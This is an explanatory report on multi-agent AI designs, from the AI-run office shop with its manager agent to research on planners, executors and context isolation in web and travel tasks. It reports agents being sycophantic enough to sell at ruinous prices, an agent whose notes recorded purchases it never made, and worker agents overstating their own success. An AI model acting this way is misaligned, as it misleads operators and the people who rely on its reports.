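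The diagnosis is plausible, though Anthropic reports no trial of a manager built on another model. Such a manager might have been just as lenient. Andon Labs had used six models in its vending machines by August 2025 and called all its agents very sycophantic, meaning they went to great lengths to please customers. Andon Labs blames training that aims to produce a helpful chatbot, and Anthropic also suspects that training for helpfulness caused many of the shop's problems. If that is right, changing the supplier may not help unless the new model was trained with a different goal.

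People were able to break the pattern. One of Andon Labs' agents ran a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and took orders that it later estimated would cost about $493,000 to fill, against $40 in revenue. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Cash was supposed to supply reminders about profit, and Andon Labs says that such reminders from its staff or from friendly customers often brought an agent back on track.

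### Procedures, tools and a separate trade

Anthropic gives more of the credit to more mundane changes. One of the most effective was a required procedure for new product requests. Claudius used to answer immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new procedure made it check both with its research tools first. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but the quotes were realistic. This kind of checklist needs no second agent, and it forces the shopkeeper to look at outside evidence, which a conversation with Cash did not.

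The new tools worked similarly. The inventory system now always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. A browser let Claudius compare suppliers' prices, and payment links let it collect payment before placing an order. It also got software for tracking customers and orders.

Anthropic did find one of the additional agents useful. Clothius designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts, hats and stress balls, using its own tools for placing images on products. Many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks it succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Clothius didn't have to judge Claudius's decisions, so it mattered less that the two might share blind spots. Clothius also had other help. For instance, it made money on some tungsten cubes, which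 became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver and stopped paying others to do the engraving.

Backlund told Latent Space that in phase two Andon Labs also split Claudius into several branches, because a single agent had to jump between unrelated orders when ten Slack conversations were open at once. Each branch had a context devoted to its own conversation and a small amount of shared memory. This isolated the contexts without using a manager. Neither company has published figures on how the change affected the shop.

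By the later part of phase two, weeks with a loss had mostly disappeared. The effect of any one change can't be isolated, because Anthropic upgraded the model, rewrote the instructions, and added tools and agents, then kept adjusting all of these as it opened machines in New York and London. Employees also grew tired of pestering Claudius for deals. That and the better instructions would each have reduced discounts even without Cash. Anthropic reports no trial comparing similar shops with and without a manager over the same weeks.

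The closest thing to such a comparison was in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where reporters tried the set-ups from both phases. Anthropic says the reporters found creative ways to get things for free, but it does not give separate results for the two set-ups. Futurism calls the trial of Claudius and Cash a disaster and says the team in charge ended it after three weeks.

### Later shops with a lead agent

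Newer models have changed what the manager does. Backlund told Latent Space that, on the latest Sonnet model, Cash takes on new projects such as a mystery box, while Claudius handles daily requests. Claudius has also become better at avoiding prices that are too low, so it needs less strict supervision. The two agents still interfere with each other. Cash once told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it, but Claudius had already begun the checkout and read the message only after completing the purchase. Backlund said that Andon Labs had explored different arrangements of agents "too little" and had only intuitions about what works.

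The company has nevertheless built larger businesses run by a hierarchy of agents. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the company's shops and cafés has a lead agent, with sub-agents for purchasing, customer communications and logistics. At one café the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made job offers.

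Results have been mixed. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna, an agent that acts as chief executive of a San Francisco shop and chooses its products and prices. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona, an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff warned that they would probably explode. In the same account, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that the café had taken more than $5,700 since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. These mistakes are errors of judgement. None of the accounts describes agents talking each other into a frenzy, but they also don't report how often anyone checked for this.

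Petersson told Lichtenberg that agents still do best at running the simplest businesses. He doubts that people could now run a vending machine much better than the agent does, but cafés are harder because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators. His company stands to gain from that view, and its own demonstration for *Fortune* in 2026 went less smoothly. About 25 editors and reporters sent an agent called Vendo dozens of simultaneous requests for conference supplies. Vendo lost track of several orders, and its notes, which it would later rely on, listed purchases it had not made. It ended up ordering everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

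## Separating a planner from an executor: Plan-and-Act and its successors

A planner that only divides a task into sub-goals has a narrower job than the manager at Anthropic's shop. Researchers can train such a planner and run the same executor with and without it, so the evidence on such planners is better controlled than anything from the shop. Most of it comes from tasks on websites, and *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the most useful comparisons.

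### One task through the loop

Plan-and-Act uses two language models, a planner and an executor. The planner receives the user's request and the HTML code of the first page, then writes a numbered plan with a reason and an instruction for each step. It is prompted to describe what each step should achieve and leave out individual clicks, but to include any detail the executor will need, such as the name of an arrival city.

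The executor receives the request, the whole plan, a list of its earlier actions and the current page's HTML. It works out which step it has reached and chooses one action, such as clicking a button or typing into a box. Between actions, the software removes redundant HTML to keep the context short. The executor still sees the entire request and plan, so this isolates context less than giving each worker only its own part.

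In one example, the user wants the number of successful orders in each month of 2022 from an online shop's administration pages. The planner writes six steps: open the orders report, set the dates, group the figures by month, generate the report, analyse it and give the answer. The executor completes the first four steps in six actions. The fifth instruction, to analyse the report, is vague because the planner wrote it before seeing the report. The table is also too long to fit on the screen.

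The full version of the system therefore replans after every action. The planner reads the current page and the earlier plans and actions, then writes a new plan for the rest of the task. In the example, the planner copies the counts for January to April from the page into the new plan. It adds May to October after the executor scrolls down, and November and December after another scroll. The executor then answers with all twelve figures. Because each new plan includes the results so far, the system needs no separate memory.

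In the published example, however, the last plan records 11 orders for November, while the executor's answer gives 5. This may be a misprint, or one of the two models may have got the number wrong.

This planner reads the raw pages itself, whereas Seymour Cash heard about customers from Claudius. The planner can therefore notice a failed search without waiting for the executor to report it. The drawback is that it has to do reading that a planner is supposed to avoid.

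### Training plans from recorded runs

A strong model that knows only the user's request tends to write plans that don't match how a particular website works. Erdogan and colleagues therefore derived plans from successful runs. GPT-4o wrote new requests similar to those in a benchmark's training set, an existing web agent attempted them, and a scoring model kept the runs it judged successful. GPT-4o then read each of these runs and wrote a plan that would have led to the same actions. It had to assign the actions, in order, to steps of the plan, so that the plan was possible on the website.

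A successful run averages about eight actions, so it yields about eight training examples for the executor but only one for the planner. To get more plans, Plan-and-Act used GPT-4o to write 10,000 further pairs of requests and plans modelled on the existing ones, which took less than an hour. It then generated 5,000 more plans for tasks similar to those the system had failed in a separate validation set. This method doesn't run the new plans on a website, so some may not work.

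The planner also needed examples of revising plans. To produce them, the researchers gave the teacher model the original plan and the part of the run before the plan had to change.

### What each part adds

The main test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites including a map, a discussion forum and a shop. A task counts as solved only if the agent completes all of it. The planner and the executor were separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B.

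| Planner | Tasks solved, untrained executor | Tasks solved, trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 36.97% |
| Untrained | 14.21% | 23.63% |
| Trained on the benchmark's own examples only | 22.42% | 20.60% |
| Trained on all the generated plans as well | 29.63% | 43.63% |
| The same, with replanning after every action | 44.24% | 53.94% |
| The same, with written reasoning before each plan and action | – | 57.58% |

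Adding an untrained planner cut the number of tasks the trained executor solved from 61 to 39, out of 165. Erdogan and colleagues think the plans didn't fit the websites and confused the executor. Full training brought the total to 72, 11 more than the executor solved alone. With so few tasks, each success rate has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so this gain of less than 7 points could be partly or even wholly due to chance.

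With replanning, the system completed another 17 tasks, and written reasoning added 6 more. The evidence for using a planner therefore comes mainly from the version that keeps revising its plan. WebRL, a single agent trained by trial and error, had already reached 49.1% on this benchmark, which is better than the result with fixed plans but worse than the result with revised ones.

The untrained executor gained more. With the best planner, it solved 44.24% of the tasks, more than the trained executor solved alone. Good plans can apparently replace a lot of executor training.

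These comparisons don't show that the planning has to come from a second agent. Replanning adds a call to the planner after every action, and the planner was trained on 15,000 extra plans for these websites. The executor alone had neither advantage, and a single agent with the same extra computation and training might have closed some of the gap.

Erdogan and colleagues also tested the system on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, where a version built on QwQ-32B solved 81.36% of the tasks. With the same model, the system solved 48.15% of the full WebArena benchmark, slightly more than the 45.7% solved by the best earlier system they list.

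### Which role needs the larger model

If one role matters more than the other, a developer could use an expensive model for that role and a cheap one elsewhere. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, tested this with a planner that revises its plan at every step, an executor (which they call an actor) and a memory manager that retrieves records of earlier successful runs.

They first measured how much dividing the work helped on four websites from WebVoyager. Separating the planner from the executor raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads screenshots, from 12.3% to 40.6%. GPT-4o rose from 20.4% to 44.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three on its own, rose only from 36.0% to 40.7%. The memory manager added another three or four points for each model. Today's leading models are much stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they may gain even less.

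Next, Wu and colleagues enlarged one role at a time and fitted y = α log(x) + β, where y is the success rate in percent and x is the model's size in billions of parameters. α was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the executor and 5.6 for the memory manager. If the logarithm is to base 10, making the planner ten times larger adds 16 percentage points to the success rate, and making the executor ten times larger adds 12.

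Enlarging the executor thus helps three quarters as much as enlarging the planner, a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. The fit is also rough, because it uses only a few model sizes and Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest model tested. Enlarging the models in all three roles together gave a coefficient of 15.6, slightly below that for the planner alone, and the formula fitted those results poorly (R² = 0.58, where 1 is a perfect fit).

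Wu and colleagues also trained the planner by trial and error on 320 tasks, leaving the other two roles unchanged. A larger model scored each run. For comparison, they gave a single agent the same training. The table shows average success rates over nine groups of web tasks.

| Model | Alone | Alone, trained | Three roles, untrained | Three roles, trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.9% | 21.1% | 12.4% | 24.0% |
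| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.5% | 26.1% | 27.4% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.9% | 30.3% | 35.2% | 35.8% |

The fairest comparison is between the two trained versions, where the divided system leads the single agent by 3 to 9 points. Training the planner did very little for the newest model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The divided system also calls a model three times per step. Wu and colleagues argue that its runs took about as long as a single agent's, but running time doesn't measure computation, and the scores in that comparison are for a trained divided system and an untrained single agent.

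Other studies also found that a poor planner hurts performance. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for planners and executors, found that most pairs of models scored around 65% or more, but pairs with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner scored only about 30%. Using the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash as the executor did not help.

A good planner doesn't have to be large, though. *MAO-ARAG* (2025) used a planner to direct document searches for question answering. After training, a planner with 1.5 billion parameters scored 53.81 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, and one with 7 billion scored 54.15, up from 50.13 before training. Erdogan and colleagues found something similar on website tasks, where an 8-billion-parameter version of their full system solved 53.33%, against 57.58% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

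In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) concluded instead that the main bottleneck was execution, such as finding the right element on a page. They tested GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 104 web tasks, and gave the models plans based on human annotations to see how well they could carry out a good plan. Their conclusion doesn't directly contradict Wu and colleagues, who measured the gain from using a larger model in each role. The executor may cause most of the failures even if a larger planner would improve results more than a larger executor.

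### A planner for existing agents

Plan-and-Act trains its planner for particular websites and works best with an executor trained alongside it. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, trained a planner called EAGLET that can be added to an executor without changing it. EAGLET reads only the task and writes one plan, which it never revises. The software inserts this plan into the executor's instructions.

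EAGLET's training is designed to reduce the risk of harmful plans. A strong model first writes plans from correct runs. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one already trained on the tasks, then attempt each task with and without the plan. The researchers discard any plan that lowers either version's score and train EAGLET on the rest.

In a second stage, EAGLET writes its own plans and is rewarded for improving the executors' results. For each executor, the reward is (1 + α)ⁿ⁻ᵐ if the plan raises the score and zero if it doesn't, where n is the number of steps the executor took without the plan, m is the number with it, and α is 0.2. A plan that raises the score and shortens a run from 14 steps to 10 gets a reward of 1.2⁴, or about 2.07.

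Si and colleagues tested EAGLET on simulated science experiments, household chores and online shopping. They compared it with using no planner and with MPO, an earlier planner trained on data that people had corrected by hand. The figures are average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Executor | No planner | MPO | EAGLET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 |
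| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 88.1 |

The gain again shrank as the executor got stronger, from about 20 points to fewer than 4. EAGLET has only 8 billion parameters, but it could still slightly help GPT-5, a much stronger model. On the household tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 75.5 alone, 79.5 with another copy of itself as the planner and 84.0 with EAGLET. Training EAGLET on unfiltered plans reduced the 84.0 to 81.7.

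Runs on the science and household tasks also became shorter. GPT-5 took 9.4 steps on average with EAGLET, compared with 11.4 without a planner and 11.8 with MPO. Si and colleagues present their planner as a remedy for mindless trial and error. The shorter runs fit that claim, but they could also come from more efficient routes through tasks that the agent would have completed anyway.

### How detailed the plan should be

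Plan-and-Act leaves some decisions to the executor. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) instead instructs its planner to write a plan that needs no judgement from the executor. This suits a weak executor, but the planner has to make decisions about files or pages it hasn't seen yet.

AdaPlan-H, the method in *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), adjusts the detail of its plans to the task. It builds plans in up to three levels, from a rough outline to finer steps. The planner learns first by imitation and then by comparing pairs of plans. The paper reports significantly better performance on two datasets and suggests that more than three levels might help further. The planner learned mainly from runs by one small executor, Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger executor might need less detail.

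Model-written plans often seem to be too detailed. Aghzal and colleagues found that human plans for their web tasks averaged 3.04 steps, while GPT-5 nano's averaged 5.51. About 29% of the model's steps matched nothing in the human plan. The model did better when it wrote its steps in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that states what must be true before an action and what will be true after it. Those plans averaged 4.39 steps, and the share of unmatched steps fell to about 15%.

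### Higher scores without a count of meltdowns

Erdogan and colleagues measure task success, as do Wu and colleagues, while Si and colleagues measure average reward and the number of steps. None of these measures counts meltdowns, so the gains may come largely from fewer ordinary mistakes.

The tasks are also short. Wu and colleagues stopped every run after 15 steps, and DeepSeek V3 typically melted down later than that on the longest tasks set by Khanal and colleagues. Planners on coding projects that last for days have far more time to make mistakes.

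The case studies by Wu and colleagues show loops both with and without a planner. In one, a single agent shopping on Amazon ignored the sidebar filters and repeated its searches until it ran out of steps. The system with a planner used the price filter and found the product. In another case, the executor opened the wrong page and the planner kept issuing the same sub-goal, despite instructions not to repeat failed actions. A count of such loops across all the runs would have been more informative than either example.

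### When the plan is wrong or out of date

The main objection to planners is that an executor with a bad plan may do worse than one with no plan. The clearest evidence comes from Plan-and-Act, where adding an untrained planner reduced the trained executor's successes by more than a third. A plan that was sensible when written can also become useless if a page changes or a search finds nothing.

Replanning is the usual response, and the evidence for it is fairly good. It raised Plan-and-Act's success rate by 10 percentage points with the fully trained executor and by almost 15 with the untrained one. Aghzal and colleagues replanned only when a checking model judged that a sub-goal had repeatedly failed. They report that even one round of replanning substantially improved success with all three models.

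But a revised plan can introduce a new error. In one of Plan-and-Act's examples, a user asks how long it takes to walk from the Carnegie Museum of Art to a library at CMU, a nearby university. The map search for "Library at CMU" returns nothing, so with a fixed plan the executor would have to choose from an empty list. The planner sensibly changes the search to libraries near CMU. But its new plan ends by identifying the closest library instead of finding the walking time, and that library may not belong to CMU. This is a small case of objective drift, which the executor may correct because it still has the original request.

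In a related result, Aghzal and colleagues found that after replanning, the share of human steps that the model's PDDL plans matched perfectly fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and the share missing altogether rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Some of this may be harmless, because a plan revised halfway through doesn't need to repeat finished steps, and there is often more than one good way to do a task. Still, the higher success rate doesn't mean that the plans got better.

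Replanning also depends on noticing that something has gone wrong. A page with plausible figures for the wrong year is harder to recognize as a failure than an empty search result. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that step-by-step feedback helps mainly when it comes from outside the agent, for example from a failed software test, rather than from the agent's own judgment of its progress.

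Frequent replanning is slow, so Erdogan and colleagues suggest letting the executor decide when to request a new plan. That would save time, but an executor that wrongly judges it is making progress is unlikely to request one.

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes another check, in which the planner and the executor each interpret the current page and the software compares their readings. If the readings conflict, the software has both examine the page again before the executor acts, without assuming that either is right. This could catch a mistake earlier than replanning, which usually starts after an action has failed. Like Cash's reviews of Claudius, it can't catch a mistake that both models make.

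### A program that chooses which agent to call

A more radical response is to take planning away from the language model and give it to a symbolic planner, a program that searches for a sequence of formal actions leading from the present situation to a goal. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) describe early methods of planning with language models as unsound and incomplete, meaning they can produce invalid plans and miss valid ones. They point to a shift towards having language models write symbolic solvers in advance. People can then verify a solver before an agent uses it, and running it takes relatively little computation.

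In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues consider using planning techniques to coordinate agents built on language models. Calling an agent could be one of the formal actions in a plan. For the report on cargo bikes, the action "collect prices" might require a list of makers and produce a table of prices, while "write forecast" might require that table. The planning program would find an order that meets these requirements and call each agent in turn. If the price agent failed, the program would record that the table was still missing and search again from there.

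Such a program can't drift from its goal, because it checks each candidate plan against a fixed statement of that goal. Its own output can't lead it into a crisis either. But someone has to write down what each agent needs and produces, and for an open-ended task such as running a shop, this may be harder than the planning itself.

The agents are also less predictable than the actions in a classical planning problem. An agent may return a table of invented prices, and the program would then mark the step as complete. Methods for planning with uncertain actions can allow for a known failure rate, but they still need a way to check whether a particular attempt succeeded. For the price table, ordinary software could open each cited page and look for the price.

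## Giving each worker only its part of the plan

The executor in Plan-and-Act still reads the whole request and the whole plan before every action. Three systems from 2026 limit each worker's context more strictly. There is little evidence that this prevents breakdowns, and in one system much of the gain depends on an ordinary program that does the bookkeeping.

### Sub-tasks in a graph

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Entangled Planning* that a single growing record mixes information from unrelated parts of a task, so an error in one part disrupts decisions in another. Their system, Task-Decoupled Planning (TDP), needs no extra training. An orchestrator, which they call the supervisor, splits the request into sub-tasks and lists the sub-tasks that each one depends on. The result is a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from each sub-task to those that need its result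 and never form a loop.

One of their examples is a five-day trip for one person from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois, on a budget of $1,900. The request doesn't name the cities, so the first sub-task is to find them. The searches for flights and accommodation both depend on that result but not on each other.

For each sub-task, a planner writes a short plan and an executor carries it out one action at a time. Both see the overall request, so they know the goal. They also see the description of their sub-task, the results it depends on and the record of their own work so far, but not other agents' history. For example, the agents looking for a hotel know the cities but never read the flight listings.

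After every action, the orchestrator judges whether the sub-task is complete, has failed or needs more steps, and whether its plan still works. In the example, the flight search finds no flight home from Peoria on the planned date, so the planner rewrites only that sub-task's plan, to look at other transport, and leaves the hotel search unchanged. After a batch of sub-tasks has finished, the orchestrator can also add, remove or reword sub-tasks in the graph.

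A repair can stay local only if the parts are independent, and here they aren't quite. The trip comes from TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips with many requirements. As Bui, Li and Liu explain in *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), TravelPlanner doesn't allow a trip to mix flights with self-driving, so a traveller who flew out can't drive home. A taxi costs $1 per kilometre in their version of the benchmark's tools, so the ride from Peoria would take well over $1,000 of the $1,900 and leave little for the hotel. It may be best to drop Peoria, but that would undo the first sub-task and the hotel search. The orchestrator could make this change when it revises the graph, but by then the other agents may have finished work that the new plan doesn't use.

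### Results and token savings

Li and colleagues tested TDP with two models on 120 TravelPlanner trips, 100 HotpotQA questions and 100 ScienceWorld tasks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and ScienceWorld is a text game of simple science experiments. The researchers compared TDP with ReAct, the standard loop in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and with Plan-and-Act, which they ran on the same two models without its trained planner. The first figure in each cell is for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the second is for GPT-4o.

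| Method | Trips meeting every requirement (of 120) | HotpotQA answers correct (of 100) | ScienceWorld score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0 / 0 | 72 / 73 | 58.3 / 50.6 |
| One plan, never revised | 1 / 2 | 55 / 61 | 39.3 / 38.8 |
| Plan-and-Act | 1 / 3 | 57 / 48 | 45.4 / 49.7 |
| TDP | 1 / 0 | 73 / 69 | 56.2 / 53.2 |

No method planned more than three acceptable trips, but TDP met more of the travellers' individual requirements, 32.5% with DeepSeek-V3.2 against 15% for ReAct, and had the highest average across six such measures. On the other two benchmarks, TDP beat the other planners but roughly matched the single agent, scoring higher in two comparisons and lower in two.

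When TDP answered a HotpotQA question, it was right 82–86% of the time, compared with about 73% for ReAct. But these percentages imply that TDP left about 15 of the 100 questions unanswered, while ReAct answered nearly all of them. Some of the unanswered runs may have looped until they hit the 30-step limit, though we can't tell because Li and colleagues did not count loops or other breakdowns.

The saving in tokens is much larger than the gain in accuracy. TDP generated 82% fewer tokens than Plan-and-Act on HotpotQA and 70–75% fewer on ScienceWorld. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it used about 1,750 output tokens per HotpotQA question instead of roughly 9,900. Plan-and-Act generates so many tokens because it keeps revising a plan for the whole task, so shorter revisions probably account for much of the saving. The comparison covers only output tokens, but context isolation should mainly reduce input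 tokens, for which Li and colleagues give no figures. They also didn't test TDP with a shared context, so their results can't separate the effect of isolation from that of the graph.

### A trip with a shared budget

HiMAP-Travel addresses the problem in the Peoria example, that parts of a trip share money and transport. It has an orchestrator (the coordinator), one worker for each day of the trip, and a monitor, which is a program without a language model.

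In one published run, the agents had to plan a three-day trip for one person from St. Petersburg to Rockford on a budget of $1,700. The orchestrator first looked up Rockford as if it were a state and found nothing. It then searched Illinois, found Rockford there and created one task each for the departure day, the full day and the return day. It chose flights for the whole trip and told all the workers that the $1,700 had to cover all three days. In the general design, the orchestrator also suggests a budget for each day, but a worker may exceed it.

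Each worker then searches for transport, a room, meals and sights for its own day, without reading what the others have searched for or considered. Up to three work at the same time. When a worker has a finished day, it submits it to the monitor, which keeps a running total of spending, a list of restaurants and attractions already taken, and a record of the trip's mode of transport. The monitor accepts the day only if

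money already committed + cost of this day ≤ total budget

and if no restaurant or attraction is already on the list. Suppose the departure day costs $800 and the return day $600, and the monitor has accepted both. If the worker for the middle day submits a plan costing $350, the total would be $1,750, so the monitor rejects it and the worker has to find something cheaper. The monitor handles one submission at a time, so two workers can't both spend the last $300.

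The list of places matters because the workers make similar choices. The restaurant search shows the cheapest places first, and two workers planning days in Rockford see the same results. Without the monitor, they would often choose the same restaurant, which TravelPlanner forbids.

A worker can reject its task if no choice will work, for example if the worker for the return day finds no flight on 18 March. It sends a short message with its status (infeasible), the type of problem (budget, time or availability) and the estimated shortfall in money. The software then stops the other workers and clears the monitor's records, and the orchestrator makes a new plan, which might switch the whole trip to driving. The orchestrator gets at most three attempts. In 47 of 71 recorded revisions, it chose a different city. Making a new plan wastes more work than TDP's local repair, but it can't leave the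 traveller with a flight out and a drive home.

### What the monitor contributes

Bui and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, to act as both orchestrator and worker in HiMAP-Travel. They compared it with DeepTravel, a single agent that plans the days in order. Both systems used the same model, training method, tools and 45 training trips. On 1,000 test trips, HiMAP-Travel met every requirement on 52.65% and the single agent on 43.98%. The single agent's results ranged from 32.5% to 50.4% over four training runs, so its best run came close to HiMAP-Travel's result.

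They then removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on 180 other trips:

| Version | Trips meeting every requirement |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.8% |
| Without bargaining | 48.9% |
| Workers run one after another | 45.6% |
| Single agent (DeepTravel) | 45.6% |
| Without the monitor | 43.2% |
| Without the orchestrator | 39.8% |

Without the monitor, the orchestrator and its isolated workers did slightly worse than the single agent, so the hierarchy alone shows no benefit here. Workers with the monitor but no orchestrator did worst of all. They overspent on 28% of trips, often because the first day used up money needed for later days.

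The monitor partly repairs damage caused by splitting the task. Unlike a single agent, isolated workers can't see which restaurants have already been booked. The monitor also gives workers an immediate and reliable warning when they break a rule, which DeepTravel lacked. No one has tested a single agent with the same monitor. It might match the full system, so it's unclear whether the gain of nearly nine points comes from hierarchy.

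It is hard to see why running workers one after another should lower the score by seven points if they still have separate contexts, an orchestrator and the monitor. Bui and colleagues don't explain the drop, and other figures in their paper conflict. They give the share of trips within budget as 71% in one place and 95% in another, and the score without the monitor as both 43.2% and 41.2%.

These conflicts matter because Bui and colleagues' most striking evidence concerns the budget. On five-day trips, the single agent kept to the budget in 98% of cases on day 1, 76% on day 3 and 42% on day 5, while HiMAP-Travel fell only from 99% to 91%. The researchers attribute the single agent's decline to constraint drift, in which a growing record draws the model's attention away from the user's conditions. This is close to objective drift as defined here, and the budget figures track one condition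 throughout the run rather than only the final score.

However, they don't say how they judged a single day against a budget for the whole trip. If they added up the costs so far, the share could only fall, because a trip that is over budget on day 3 is still over budget on day 5. The decline is also hard to reconcile with the results they report by difficulty, where the single agent's budget violations were at 7% even on the hardest trips. The context window in training was only 8,192 tokens, which is very small by current standards, and the single agent used about 12,300 on a seven-day trip, so some of its trouble may come from this limit.

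The gain was about 11 points on easy and medium trips but only 3.4 on hard ones, which tend to have more days, cities and requirements. If isolation worked mainly by preventing drift, we would expect it to help most on the hard trips.

The workers also overestimated their own success. After up to three rounds, they had declared 176 of 180 trips feasible, but only about 95 met every requirement. Many failures involved rules that the monitor doesn't check. For example, the system satisfied requests about house rules, such as allowing children, only 33% of the time. HiMAP-Travel's clearest improvement is speed. It planned a seven-day trip in 72 seconds instead of 190, although it used about 15% more tokens.

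### An executor that sees only its sub-goal

In *Multi²*, Park and Kwon (2026) explicitly target objective drift, which they point out can build up from small errors in carrying out a plan, even when the plan is sound. Their planner, which they call System 1, and their executor, System 2, use the same small language model, but each has its own set of additional trained weights.

The planner reads the request, the list of commands so far and the latest observation, then writes one sub-goal. The executor reads only the sub-goal and the latest observation. In one ScienceWorld task, the request is to boil water and the agent starts in a bedroom. The planner tells the executor to go to the kitchen. The executor opens the door, walks through and marks the sub-goal as done. The planner then writes the next one.

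This isolation is stricter than in TDP, whose executor still sees the request. An executor that doesn't know about the water can't replace boiling it with another aim, but it also can't recognise when a sub-goal makes no sense. The executor decides when it has finished, so the planner can catch a premature "done" only if the latest observation shows that the sub-goal is unfinished.

Park and Kwon train the two agents differently. The planner learns to imitate sub-goals that a program extracted from GPT-4 Turbo's recorded runs. The executor learns from the same runs but favours their better actions. A second network, the critic, estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would typically achieve from that position. Training weights each recorded action by exp(βA), with β set to 10, so an action with an advantage of 0.1 counts about 2.7 times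 as much as an average one. Another term in the training objective rewards the executor for choosing actions that the critic rates highly, even if they differ from the recording.

Next, the executor practises in the game itself and learns from the results, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The planner doesn't change during this stage.

Multi² scores far higher than untrained agents, but mostly because of its training. With Qwen-2.5 3B, the smallest of the three main models, an untrained ReAct agent scored 20.8% on ScienceWorld tasks similar to those in training, while Multi² scored 60.7% even before practising in the game. A single agent trained with the same method on recorded runs scored 56.0%, so the hierarchy adds only about 5 of the 40 points. On unfamiliar tasks it adds less than 3 points, with Multi² scoring 29.0% and the single agent 26.4%.

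When the planner and executor shared one set of additional weights, the score fell to 45.6%, about ten points below the single agent. Bui and colleagues found the reverse with HiMAP-Travel, which scored 52.8% with one shared model for its two roles and 44.7% with separate models. It is not yet settled whether a planner and its executor should be the same trained model.

### How Park and Kwon measure drift

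Park and Kwon test "drift robustness" by comparing ordinary task scores on easy, medium and hard ScienceWorld tasks. They sort the tasks by the average number of steps that Multi² itself took before it succeeded or failed, and divide them into three groups of similar size. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores of prompted agents fall sharply on harder tasks, while Multi² holds up better than the other agents. Park and Kwon report no rate of drift for any agent, so the results don't show how much Multi² reduces it.

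Its scores still fall considerably with length. With Qwen-2.5 3B, after practice in the game, they were:

| Tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those in training | 81.0% | 68.2% | 59.2% |
| Unfamiliar | 42.2% | 27.5% | 17.1% |

Scores that fall as tasks get longer are weak evidence of drift, since even an agent that always remembers its goal has more chances to make a mistake on a longer task. An agent may also do better on long tasks simply because it issues fewer invalid commands, which the executor's training encourages. Either effect could produce the pattern that Park and Kwon attribute to drift.

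Sorting tasks by Multi²'s own run length also means that the groups don't show how each agent performs on its own long runs, because a task that is long for Multi² may be short for another agent. The sorting doesn't favor Multi², though. If Multi² gets stuck on a task until it runs out of steps, that task is likely to end up in the hard group and lower its score there.

Park and Kwon also publish example runs in which agents had to find a plant and move it to a coloured box. The ReAct agent clearly lost its purpose when it wrote that it needed to focus on a non-living thing, chose a cupboard and moved it to a sink. Another single agent reached the greenhouse, chose an avocado tree and then repeated the same command, a loop that may not involve drift. Two hierarchies also issued invalid commands. Each system has only one example run, and the starting rooms and target boxes differ between runs.

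Park and Kwon say that practice in ScienceWorld taught the agent to loop less, but they give no numbers. ScienceWorld returns the same message for every unrecognised command, so a short program could have counted the rejected and repeated commands in all the runs.

Their closest measure of drift comes from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, where they traced only 2 of 54 failed runs on familiar tasks and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones to wrong or poor sub-goals. This suggests that the planner rarely loses the goal, but they made no such count for a single agent, which may rarely lose it in this game either. The other failures came mainly from the executor, as Aghzal and colleagues found with web agents, and a planner that keeps track of the goal does little to prevent those.

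### When the orchestrator's context fills up

Isolation shortens the workers' contexts, but some agent still has to track the whole task. In TDP, the orchestrator does this. It checks every action, and when it revises the graph, it reads a history of actions and observations along with the state of every sub-task. On a long enough task, the orchestrator could end up with the long, mixed record that Li and colleagues set out to avoid, and its mistakes affect all the other agents.

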